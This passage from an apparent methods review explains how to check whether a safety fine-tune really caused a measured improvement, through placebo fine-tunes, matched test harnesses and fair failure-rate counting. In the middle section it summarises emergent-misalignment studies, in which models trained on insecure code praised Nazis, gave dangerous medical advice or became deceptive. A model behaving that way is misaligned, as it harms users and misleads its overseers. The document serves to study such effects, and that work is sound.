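Open-RS3 is the clearest case of a gain that nearly disappeared on re-examination. Its developers reported 46.7% on AIME 2024, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, one point above the starting model's score. Tu and colleagues independently measured 30.9%.

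However, a test of 30 problems can easily miss a real gain. In the re-test, STILL-3 scored six points above the starting model on AIME 2024, but Hochlehnert and colleagues did not count this as a significant improvement, so its gain is unproven.

Regression to the mean may explain why gains on AIME 2024 shrank so much in the table above, because developers often feature this test in their announcements and may use it to choose among versions of a model. Neither audit tested this explanation. Developers may instead have overfitted their models to the 2024 contest, which Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect because many gains did not carry over to the 2025 contest.

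Xu and colleagues ran the same recipes three times on Qwen3-8B to measure the variation between training runs, which repeated tests miss. When the model learned from answers that its own attempts agreed on, its AIME accuracy changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. A developer who ran the recipe only once might have reported an improvement or a decline. Learning from a stronger model's answers raised accuracy by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points, much more than the variation between runs.

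They also gave an untrained copy of the model the same tests. The copy answered each of 200 problems once per test, and between two tests it appeared to learn six problems and forget nine, although nobody had changed it. Most of these flips came from the way the server processed several requests at once. They occurred even though the model always chose its most probable next word, which many researchers assume gives the same answer every time.

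Xu and colleagues' test of ten mildly harmful requests suggested that training a model on its own answers had made it refuse 10 percentage points less often. Three repeats with 50 requests gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and only the 11.5-point drop was statistically significant. They concluded that any change was smaller than about eleven points, so a drop large enough to matter in practice is still possible.

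### Contamination and leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test reaches a model during training and makes its score misleading. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathered reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields, and a later count reached about 650 papers in 30 fields. Most of these papers use machine learning to make predictions in other sciences, such as medicine and political science. The survey counts only papers in which someone had already found an error, so it shows that leakage is widespread but not what share of papers have it.

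In language models, leakage usually takes the form of contamination, where test questions and their answers appear in the training text. Contamination from pre-training can distort a before-and-after comparison even though the starting and treated models share it. The starting model may have memorized answers that it rarely produces under the test prompt. Further training can then make the model produce them more often, which looks like better reasoning.

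Researchers test for memorized questions by showing a model the first part of each problem and checking whether it can complete the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model from Meta. Tu and colleagues showed the Qwen model 80% of each problem and counted correct final answers. It got 58.0% right on MATH-500 and none on AIME 2025, which was too new to be in its training data.

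The contrast between the two tests is weaker evidence of memorization than it looks, because AIME problems are much harder. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the same model solved only 8.7% of the 2025 problems even with the full text. Recovering the exact missing words is better evidence, but Tu and colleagues warn that this probe can miss contamination when the training text contained a reworded version of the question.

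Problems the model can't have seen before provide a cleaner test. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, but random and incorrect rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise found only a marginal gain from random rewards on another problem set without leaked questions.

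Contamination may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* describes two rival accounts. In one, a feature of the training method strengthens the model's existing habit of reasoning through computer code. In the other, the gains depend on how strong the model already is, and some models outside the Qwen family improve too. The studies used different prompts and training settings, and the review does not settle which account is right. Under any of the three accounts, the model learned nothing from random rewards about which answers were correct.

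### Software errors

A bug in the training code can make a new method look better than it is by weakening the method it is compared against. Developers often train a model first to imitate worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Several research groups proposed mixing the two stages and reported better results. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this advantage to two bugs that had damaged the imitation stage in the comparison models.

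To save memory, training programs divide each batch of examples into small portions and add up the corrections from each. Under certain memory settings, a bug in the DeepSpeed library passed on only the first portion's corrections. A second bug, in the OpenRLHF library, gave every portion equal weight even when one contained much more text than another. Fixing both bugs raised the average score after the imitation stage from 48.3% to 54.0%, close to the 53.8% from an independently written library. The mixed methods ran on different software without the DeepSpeed bug, so that bug lowered only the scores they were compared with.

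With the bugs fixed, the standard two-stage method averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2% for SRFT, the best published mixed method. SRFT still led on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5% to 59.9%.

SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason. SRFT's developers trained the baseline with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one-tenth of the usual value. Better settings reduced SRFT's lead over imitation alone from 7.6 points to 2.1. Limozin and colleagues could not fully confirm the training setup for two of the five mixed methods. They also point out that adding a mixed stage after properly done imitation training might still help.

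The same kind of error could affect a placebo fine-tune. If a bug kept the placebo from learning as much as the treated model, the developer would credit the safety examples with effects that came from training harder.

### Gains that survived

Audits have also confirmed some gains. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) applied five scoring methods to the same saved mathematics answers. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts rose by about 30 percentage points after training, and their results differed by at most 1.1 points for any version of the model. The gain on programming tasks remained unresolved, partly because the original judge's verdicts on individual answers were no longer available.

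In the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues, reinforcement learning did improve models that had received little earlier fine-tuning. Three recipes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. Training on worked solutions from stronger models also gave large gains, which mostly carried over to the newer AIME contest.

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for this mixed record. Ordinary reinforcement learning helped across the models and tasks tested, but surprising shortcuts, such as training on one example, worked mainly when the model was already good at the task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a compatible result from controlled experiments. Reinforcement learning added new ability only when pre-training had left room for improvement and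 the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard.

Training can also produce a real gain without teaching a new ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterward. The untrained model solved every one when given 64 attempts at each. This is a good reason to doubt that training taught the model new mathematics, but little reason to doubt that the model now answers better on the first attempt. Most safety claims are likewise about how a model responds on the first attempt.

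Re-examination sometimes strengthens a claim. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applied stricter statistics to earlier results from the same developers. One large effect held up. The paper withdrew a claim that rested on a single training run, but could state a third finding, about a harmful side effect of one training method, more firmly than before.

### From mathematics to safety

There seem to be fewer audits of safety claims. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2024) re-tested two safeguards meant to preserve a model's safety training after its release. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Few Steps Further* that changing the random seed, training program or prompt template was enough to overturn the original conclusions. In their own follow-up on six safeguards and four models, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues found that the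 protection mostly did not last, although one safeguard held up on one model.

Chance, unequal budgets and software errors should affect safety tests much as they affect mathematics tests, because they don't depend on the subject of the test. Contamination differs because a safety prompt often has no single answer to memorize. The main risk is training on leaked test prompts.

The effect of a weak baseline is harder to predict in safety tests than in mathematics. In mathematics, nearly any fault in the harness lowers a model's score, so a badly tested starting model makes the training look better. In a safety test, a starting model that rambles or stops early may look harmless because it never finishes a harmful answer, which would hide a real improvement. A wrong chat template could instead exaggerate the improvement by keeping the starting model's earlier safety training from taking effect.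 The mathematics audits therefore don't justify assuming that safety gains are always overstated, or reducing them by a standard percentage.

The largest difference is in scoring. When two programs disagree about a mathematics answer, it is usually possible to find out which is right. Tu and colleagues note that there is often no automatic check for whether a refusal is appropriate, so researchers rely on language models as judges, and that small changes in the setup can shift the judges' scores by as much as the reported gains. Better judges would reduce this problem but not remove it, because two careful people can disagree about whether a general warning about a dangerous chemical counts as harmful help without either being mistaken. An auditor can show how much the gain changes under each definition of harmful help, but can't correct it to a single true value. Some kinds of fabrication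 can be checked more like mathematics answers, since anyone can look up whether a cited court case exists.

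## Which comparison models does a study need?

Comparing the starting model with the fine-tuned model shows the overall effect of a fine-tuning run. A study needs more comparison models to find out whether the safety examples caused that effect, or whether a well-written prompt would have worked as well without training. This section calls each model in the comparison an arm, the medical term for a group in a trial.

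### The starting model, tested again

The easiest comparison model to obtain is the saved copy of the starting model. The developer should run it again in the same harness as the fine-tuned model instead of reusing an old published score. It also needs careful testing, because weak baselines have inflated many reported gains in mathematics.

With this arm alone, a developer can claim that the fine-tuning run lowered the measured failure rate. That may be enough for someone who only has to choose between the old model and the new one.

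### The starting model with a safety prompt

A system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message, can lower the failure rate by itself.

A comparison of two related models shows how large that effect can be. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a computer-security model, passed 95.00% of HarmBench, a test made of harmful requests, while the general-purpose baseline, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, passed 62.75%. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct had no dedicated safety training, so such training cannot explain the 32-point gap. Its developers had, however, built a detailed system prompt into its chat template.

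The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that a sister model passed 54.25% without a prompt adapted from that one and 93.00% with it. The missing comparison is the Llama baseline with the same prompt, which would have shown how much of the 32 points the prompt explains.

Safety prompts don't always work this well. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a request's harmful purpose became clear only when the model combined several pieces of information. A prompt asking the model to consider the harm of the combined information made all three tested models safer but did not reliably solve the problem.

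If a safety prompt makes the starting model do as well as the treated model, the improvement did not require training, but training can still help. Suppose the starting model fails on 40% of test prompts without a safety prompt and on 10% with one, while the treated model fails on 12% without it and 9% with it. Training lowers the failure rate by 28 points for users who get the model without the safety prompt, and by one point for users who get it with the prompt. Both are real effects of training. For a company that always runs its model with the safety prompt, the training is close to unnecessary, at least on this test.

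If the developer instead tested the treated model with the prompt and the starting model without it, the failure rate would fall from 40% to 9%, but the prompt alone could account for 30 of those 31 points. The developer can't attribute the drop to the training until both models have been tested with the same prompt.

Training may still be worthwhile, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can delete its system prompt. Users can also modify or override the system prompt of Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, as its developers note. For a fair comparison, the developer should also put serious effort into the prompt. If they spend weeks on the training data and five minutes on the prompt, the results will mostly reflect that difference in effort.

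### A placebo fine-tune

Fine-tuning shifts a model toward the length, format and subject of its training answers, and it can weaken behaviors the model learned earlier. A placebo fine-tune should produce the same changes without teaching the safety content.

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, deliberately made a small Qwen model worse by training it on bad medical advice that played down symptoms. As a placebo, they trained another copy on correct medical advice with the same settings. They then gave the original model and both trained copies 93 descriptions of medical emergencies. A program searched the answers for certain phrases to count how often each model recommended urgent care.

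| Model | Recommended urgent care | Change from starting model (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.0% | | |
| Trained on bad advice | 10.8% | −18.3 | −29.0 to −8.6 |
| Placebo, trained on correct advice | 36.6% | +7.5 | −4.3 to +18.3 |

The plain before-and-after change is a fall of 18.3 points. The placebo moved in the other direction, although not significantly, so the contrast between the two fine-tuned models is larger. It is a difference-in-differences, the treated model's change minus the placebo's:

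(10.8 − 29.0) − (36.6 − 29.0) = 10.8 − 36.6 = −25.8 points

The starting model's score cancels out, so a badly tested starting model can't distort this contrast. Its 95% interval runs from −37.6 to −14.0.

Which number is correct depends on the purpose. The 18.3-point fall is the effect of training on bad advice compared with no training, and the 25.8-point gap is the effect compared with training on good advice. Some of that gap may come from the good advice, which presumably tells people with chest pain to call an ambulance.

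The placebo makes generic drift from fine-tuning an unlikely explanation, since this matched run did not produce a similar fall. Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that it rules drift out, but the interval for the placebo's effect is wide. The placebo may have had no effect, or it may have raised the rate by as much as the bad advice lowered it.

In a second experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, Ciaperoni and colleagues added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each emergency. The starting model then recommended urgent care significantly more often, while the model trained on bad advice hardly reacted. A before-and-after test would have attributed this lost sensitivity to the bad advice. However, a placebo model trained on creative writing showed no significant reaction either, and the two fine-tuned models' reactions differed by only 3.2 points, with an interval from −12.9 to 7.5. The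 experiment therefore doesn't show that the bad advice was responsible, though the interval is wide enough to allow a real difference between the two models.

The same creative-writing placebo barely changed the main outcome. Without the added words, the placebo model recommended urgent care in 48.4% of the emergencies, compared with 46.2% for the starting model and 2.2% for the model trained on bad advice. The drop to 2.2% was clearly caused by the medical training.

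### Where matched controls come from

Much of this practice comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the 2025 experiment that revealed the effect, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

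*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls in that experiment. One learned to write secure code in response to the same prompts. The other learned the same insecure code, but the users in its training data asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control became broadly misaligned on the original test.

The secure-code control rules out the explanation that any fine-tuning on code in this format would have had the same effect. The educational control rules out the explanation that producing insecure code harms the model regardless of the reason. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the code mattered.

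In later tests reported in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on the educational data still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and then reworded the test questions to resemble the training prompts. On average, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none under the standard wording. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero under both wordings. The older GPT-4o showed little of this effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

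So the educational control had picked up some of the broad misbehavior, but the original test missed it. A developer should run every test on both the placebo and the treated model, including tests worded like the training data.

### Matched controls on a larger scale

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark around such controls. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and on a benign control for each dataset. Twelve of the controls reused the original prompts and replaced only the answers. They then tested the models for eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data.

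They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse. If *r* is the rate of bad behavior before training and *r*′ the rate afterward, then

shift = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A shift of 0 means no change, 1 means the model now always misbehaves, and a negative shift means it improved. The 104 controls shifted by −0.023 on average, while their misaligned counterparts shifted by 0.233, so the content of the answers explains nearly all of the average harm.

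The controls also changed, though. Their shifts had a standard deviation of 0.063, so a single treated model with a shift of 0.1 would be hard to tell from an unusual control. On deception, the controls shifted by −0.114 and their counterparts by +0.429, so about a fifth of the gap came from the controls becoming less deceptive.

One control, Ministral-3-14B trained on *secure* code, shifted by 0.275, more than the average misaligned model. No other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code dataset was also the only control dataset that did not reuse its counterpart's prompts. Domingues and colleagues suspect that training on code in general caused part of the shift. If so, it had little effect on the other seven models, whose secure-code controls all stayed below 0.090. Ministral was also the most easily misaligned model in the study, and because each combination was trained only once, the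 large shift may have been due to chance.

(Dubiński and colleagues describe the original secure-code data as using the same prompts as the insecure data. Either the benchmark used a different version or one of the descriptions is mistaken.)

A developer who compared Ministral only with its starting model would have attributed the whole change to the insecure code. With the control, the developer could attribute at most the difference between the insecure-code model and the control model to the insecure code.

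### What has to match

A good placebo uses the same learning rate, batch size and number of training steps as the treated model. Its data should also resemble the safety data in prompts, format and length. Refusals are short, so if the placebo were trained on long essays, the two models might differ only because the treated model became terse, as GPT-4 did between March and June 2023.

A study also needs comparison models trained on similarly varied answers. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the effect of training on refusals rather than helpful answers from the effects of other features of the data. One arm had 1,000 different helpful answers, but the two refusal arms had only 1 and 154 different refusals. Some of the models trained on refusals began refusing indiscriminately, which is enough to produce a perfect safety score. Even where that did not happen,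 the difference could have come from either the refusals themselves or their repetitiveness. The paper counts the control as unresolved and suggests writing a varied refusal for every prompt.

Models trained with the same settings may not learn equally well. Domingues and colleagues trained every model on false answers and checked whether it gave more false answers on subjects absent from the training data. The shift was 0.974 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.000 for Qwen3.8-27B, although the check used only 23 questions. They suggest that their method reached less of the Qwen model because of its unusual architecture. If a placebo model failed to learn in this way, it would seem harmless only for that reason. Researchers can catch this easily by measuring how well each model has learned its own training data.

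The training method should match too. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) studied whether a defense against one risk makes a model worse on another. For four cases in which it did, they trained placebos on school mathematics problems, with the same learning rate, number of steps and batch size as the defense. The table gives each change as a percentage of the starting model's risk score, and the last column is the defense's change minus the placebo's.

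| Defense and model | Risk measured | Change after defense | Change after placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (NPO), Llama-3.2-1B | Complying with requests for illegal acts | +35.2% | −5.8% | 41.0 |
| Fairness (Unbias), Llama-3.2-1B | Disagreeing with people about privacy | +35.7% | +10.1% | 25.6 |
| Fairness (Unbias), Llama-3.1-8B | Disagreeing with people about privacy | +19.6% | −12.5% | 32.1 |
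| Fairness (Task Vector), Gemma-2-2B | Complying with requests for illegal acts | +56.3% | +19.9% | 36.4 |

None of the placebos reproduced the full increase, so fine-tuning in general doesn't fully explain it. But the placebos used ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. NPO is an unlearning method with a different objective, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the privacy data from that of the unlearning procedure.

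Meng and colleagues also picked these four cases because the defense had increased the risk. Because of regression to the mean, new training runs of the same defenses would probably show somewhat smaller increases. The placebos were not selected this way, so the differences in the last column are probably a little too large.

### What counts as a placebo when all data teaches something

No training data is as inert as a sugar pill. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, training on school mathematics raised one risk by a fifth and lowered another by an eighth. It also made one Llama model worse and a larger one better on the same privacy measure, so a developer can't rely on a placebo result from another model.

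Ordinary fine-tuning tends to make models more likely to fulfill harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on versions of two popular general question-and-answer datasets that contained no safety-related questions. For every combination of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of 440 unsafe requests than the starting model did.

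According to *DataShield* (2026), models trained on harmless data can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but they comply more readily. The damage can also appear where few developers would look. In *SoK* (2025), two families of models wrote code with more security flaws after training on text unrelated to programming, although the code worked as well as before.

A safety dataset can look better against a placebo than in a before-and-after test if the rest of the training makes the model less safe. Suppose the starting model fulfills 20% of harmful requests, the treated model 15% and the placebo 35%. The treated model's rate is only 5 points below the starting model's but 20 points below the placebo's, because the safety examples also prevented a 15-point increase from the rest of the training. A developer who is going to fine-tune the model anyway, for example to improve its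 writing, should use the 20-point difference to decide whether to include safety examples, while one whose only aim is safety and who could keep the starting model should use the 5-point difference. It would be misleading to tell users that the new model is a 20-point improvement over the old one.

The right placebo depends on the question, so a developer has to choose the question first. A placebo trained on unrelated data, such as creative writing, shows whether the treated model differs from one that had the same amount of some other training. If the safety examples were part of a larger mix, the developer can replace them with the same number of ordinary examples of similar length. This comparison is the most direct test of whether the safety examples mattered in that mix.

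Training a comparison model on the same prompts with reversed answers matches the safety data most closely, but the difference between the two models then combines two effects. If cautious answers lower the failure rate by 10 points and reckless answers raise it by 15, the models differ by 25 points, only 10 of which are due to the safety data. The medical experiment by Ciaperoni and colleagues has this problem in reverse, because its placebo model was trained on good advice.

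A placebo dataset is also hard to design for safety fine-tuning. A dataset that teaches refusal pairs harmful requests with refusals, so a placebo with the same requests needs different answers. Compliant answers would train the opposite behavior. The closest to a neutral answer is whatever the starting model would have written.

### A model trained on its own answers

Fraser and colleagues built this arm to test whether the process of fine-tuning or the content of the data reduces safety. They kept the questions from both collections, had Llama-3.2-1B write the answers, and then trained the same model on those answers. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

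The models trained on their own answers fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than the models trained on harmless human-written answers. With one of the collections, the model trained on its own answers was slightly safer than the starting model after one pass through the data, but slightly less safe after more passes. Both arms used the same training software, weight compression and number of examples, so these mechanical parts of fine-tuning can't explain most of the loss of safety. Fraser and colleagues attribute it to the newness of the human-written answers, in content or format.

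The result says less about content than it first appears to, because a model has little to learn from its own answers. Fine-tuning on an answer *y* adjusts the weights in the direction that makes *y* more likely, which is the gradient of log *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the model's probability of giving that answer. If the answers are random samples from the model itself, the average adjustment at the start of training is

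Σ *p*(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0

The individual adjustments cancel on average because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. In practice, the weights do move, though usually not far, because the sample is finite and developers often generate answers with less randomness than the model naturally has.

The experiment therefore shows that the fine-tuning procedure itself does little harm, but not which feature of the human-written answers was harmful. Any data that changed the weights as much might have been as bad. In a safety study, this arm is a good check on the training software but a weak substitute for a placebo dataset that gives the model something to learn.

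Dubiński and colleagues had the same problem when they trained models on the models' own wrong answers to trivia questions. To keep the adjustments from becoming negligible, they removed every answer containing a word that began with "a". A placebo could likewise train the model on its own answers, filtered to teach it a small, arbitrary habit unrelated to safety.

### Several doses

A developer can also train several models with different amounts of safety data. If the failure rate falls steadily as the amount rises, the improvement is less likely to be the result of one lucky run. The total amount of training should stay the same, with ordinary examples filling the rest of each dataset. Otherwise, models with more safety data would also train for more steps, and the extra steps might cause the improvement. The model trained only on ordinary examples serves as the control.

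A behavior need not increase in proportion to the data that causes it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat in different proportions and tested GPT-4o with a prompt that asked for answers in the form of code. When insecure code was 20% of the training data, 22.3% of answers were misaligned, and when it was 90%, only 25.0% were. On some individual questions, the rate peaked at a middle dose and then fell. To check this, they trained six models at each of three doses, and the peaks were too large to be chance. So a flat or uneven response doesn't refute a claim that the data had an effect. The problem would not have arisen with no insecure code, but a developer who tested only the 20% and 90% mixes might have concluded that the amount hardly mattered.

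Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair models trained on insecure code, using 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. More examples produced fewer misaligned answers. After 10,000, the rate was close to zero on the standard test and 0.41% with the coding prompt. Much of the repair may have come from ordinary further training rather than from the harmlessness of the examples. The number of training steps rose with the number of examples, and Dubiński and colleagues report consistent results with Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers.

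### Choosing the arms

Few developers can afford every arm. The starting model and the prompted starting model need no training, so a study should almost always include them. A developer who can pay for only one extra fine-tune should usually train on the original mix with the safety examples replaced, because that comparison comes closest to testing the claim that most safety reports make. Each fine-tuned arm needs more than one training run.

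The claims in the table apply only if the treated model does better than the comparison model under the same test conditions, and by more than chance would explain.

| Comparison model | Rival explanation it removes | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, tested again now | The harness, judge or internet changed between tests | The fine-tuning run as a whole lowered the measured failure rate |
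| Starting model with a good safety prompt, against the treated model with the same prompt | The improvement came from a new prompt | Training adds something that this prompt does not provide |
| Placebo trained on unrelated data | Any further training would have done the same | This training did more for safety than an equal amount of other training |
| Same mix with the safety examples replaced by ordinary ones | The rest of the mix caused the improvement | The safety examples lowered the failure rate |
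| Same prompts with the answers reversed | The prompts, subject or format caused the difference | The content of the answers matters, though the gap overstates what the safety answers did |
| Model trained on its own answers | The training software or procedure caused the change | The new data was needed for the improvement |
| Several doses, with total training held constant | One lucky run, or the number of training steps | More safety data produces a larger improvement, within the range tested |

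## Which test conditions must be the same for every model?

Adding comparison models helps only if every model is tested the same way. In a matched harness, every model gets the same prompts, settings, tools and scoring, which makes measurement errors more likely to cancel out. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much scores can change when one part of the harness changes. The study tested six models on four safety tests, both directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools or call it several times per question.

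Two of the scaffolds lowered the average share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. The third split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and combined the results. It lowered the share by 7.3 points, but much of this loss came from a change in the test's format, because most of the questions were multiple-choice and the splitting usually dropped the answer options. When Gringras put the options back on two of the tests, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

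### Matching the harness item by item

For each setting, the table gives a mismatch that would make the treated model look safer than it is. The opposite mismatch would hide a real improvement.

| Setting | Mismatch that favors the treated model |
|---|---|
| Prompt set and version | It gets milder wording, or an answer format that suits it better |
| Chat template | The starting model runs without the template from its earlier safety training |
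| System prompt | Only the treated model gets safety instructions |
| Temperature (randomness of word choice) | It runs at a lower temperature in a test that counts the worst of several answers |
| Token limit (maximum answer length) | It has a lower limit, which cuts off harmful answers |
| Reasoning effort (amount of thinking before answering) | Differs from model to model |
| Tools and search | Only the treated model can look facts up |
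| Number of attempts | It gets fewer chances to fail |
| Stopping rule | Its conversations end before errors build up |
| Answer extraction | The program misses more of its failures |
| Retries | The harness asks again when the starting model refuses |
| Outer filters (separate programs that block requests or answers) | Only the treated model has one |
| Hardware and date | No predictable direction |

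Small changes in prompt wording can have large effects on how often a model declines to answer. De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, asked seven models to rate a speaker's pain from transcripts of neutral sentences. The transcripts contained no information about pain, so any confident rating was a fabrication. With polite prompts, six of the models declined nearly every time. When the prompt claimed that a doctor needed a number immediately, the same model's rate of declining could vary from 18% to 100% across several equivalent phrasings.

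The answer format matters as much. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models how people had reacted to a post without showing them the replies. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of its free-text answers, but in all 40 trials when it had to fill in a form with a required field for the public mood. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 55% to zero because it refused to fill in the form. A tester therefore can't correct for a change of format by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

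Models also differ in how strongly they react to a system prompt. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports a trial of four system prompts on 36 biology questions. The refusal rates of Anthropic's models varied by at most 6.7 points. The other models' rates varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because of one prompt that explicitly stressed safety.

Temperature seems to affect individual answers more than average failure rates. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts in different runs. But in *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that fabrication rates were largely stable across temperatures.

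Temperature can also interfere with scoring. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), the share of one model's refusals that began with a standard phrase fell from 75.8% to 51.1% as the temperature rose from 1 to 2. A program that looks for those phrases would miss more refusals at the higher setting and could count them as harmful answers.

More reasoning can raise or lower failure rates. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked models factual questions without web access. Going from the least to the most reasoning raised the share of wrong answers by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 25 points for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini. The effect may be small in some newer models. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5's fabrication rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every effort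 level. Reasoning can also change how often models behave harmfully. *HireWatch* (2026), a test of compliance with US employment law, pressured models with a company policy memo. Turning on a little reasoning raised the violation rate by a median of 6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 points for Qwen3 235B.

Changing the reasoning effort often changes other test conditions. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) points out that switching reasoning on or off, or changing the effort level of gpt-oss, also alters the template or system prompt. Longer reasoning can also use up the token limit. In *PhantomBench* (2026), gpt-oss-20b often exceeded the limit at medium and high effort, and *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes two models that sometimes used all 16,384 tokens without giving an answer. The effect on the failure rate depends on how the harness counts missing answers. A tester who raises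 the effort should also raise the token limit and report how many answers are missing.

Web search usually reduces fabrication. Fan and colleagues asked models for cited answers on law, research, medicine and programming. Search cut the average fabrication rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on, though Opus did slightly worse on programming with search. If both models can search, they also need to use the same search engine. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives every model the same engine and the same description of it.

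In longer conversations, the stopping rule must be the same for every model. Fan and colleagues found that fabrication increased over three rounds of questions in the subjects that required citations, partly because models repeated their own earlier false references. It decreased in programming, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. In either case, a one-question test of one model would not be comparable to a three-question test of another.

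Retries are easy to overlook because the test harness may make them automatically. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses. If the harness mistakes refusals for technical errors and asks up to two more times, the measured compliance rate rises to about 14%.

Extraction errors can be larger than most training effects. Gringras read the answers next to their scores and found that a bug in one extraction rule had produced a false gap of 48 points. Scoring refusals by keywords would also have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

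The company that hosts a model can affect its test results. Gringras's program failed to read 3.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice answers from one host and 0.6% from each of two others. Gringras also discarded 2,000 answers that came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro by mistake. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that switching between two testing programs changed one model's mathematics score from 22.2% to 17.7% and left another's unchanged. The best protection is to run both models in the same period, on the same machines or host, alternating between them and recording which version answered.

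### One answer or many

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study in which one method of eliciting harmful answers succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The study collected 392 answers to each request with the first method and used a program to pick the most harmful-looking one, but collected only one answer to each request with the second. The 89% figure therefore comes close to measuring how often at least one of 392 answers is harmful.

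Let *p* be the chance that a model fails on a given prompt in one answer. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *K* answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 0.98. So a model that fails 1% of the time on each prompt has a failure rate of 1% under one counting rule and 98% under the other. Both figures are correct, but they are different *estimands* (the exact quantities that a study sets out to estimate).

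A tester can't convert one rate into the other by putting the average failure rate into the formula, because *p* differs between prompts. The two rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose the starting model always fails on 20 of 100 prompts and never on the rest, while the treated model fails 2% of the time on every prompt. The failure rate per answer falls from 20% to 2%, so training has made the model much safer for someone who asks once. But the share of prompts with at least one failure in 49 answers rises from 20% to about 63%, so the model is less safe against someone who keeps trying.

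Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in two small Llama models. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests at each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. The failure rate per answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one failure in 49 answers rose with temperature. This happened because more randomness gave a small chance of failure to many requests that the models had answered safely at lower temperatures.

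The right measure depends on who will use the model. The failure rate per answer suits ordinary users who ask a question once. For someone who can try repeatedly, the chance of at least one failure in *K* tries is more relevant, with *K* set to a realistic number. In either case, *K* and the temperature must be the same for both models.

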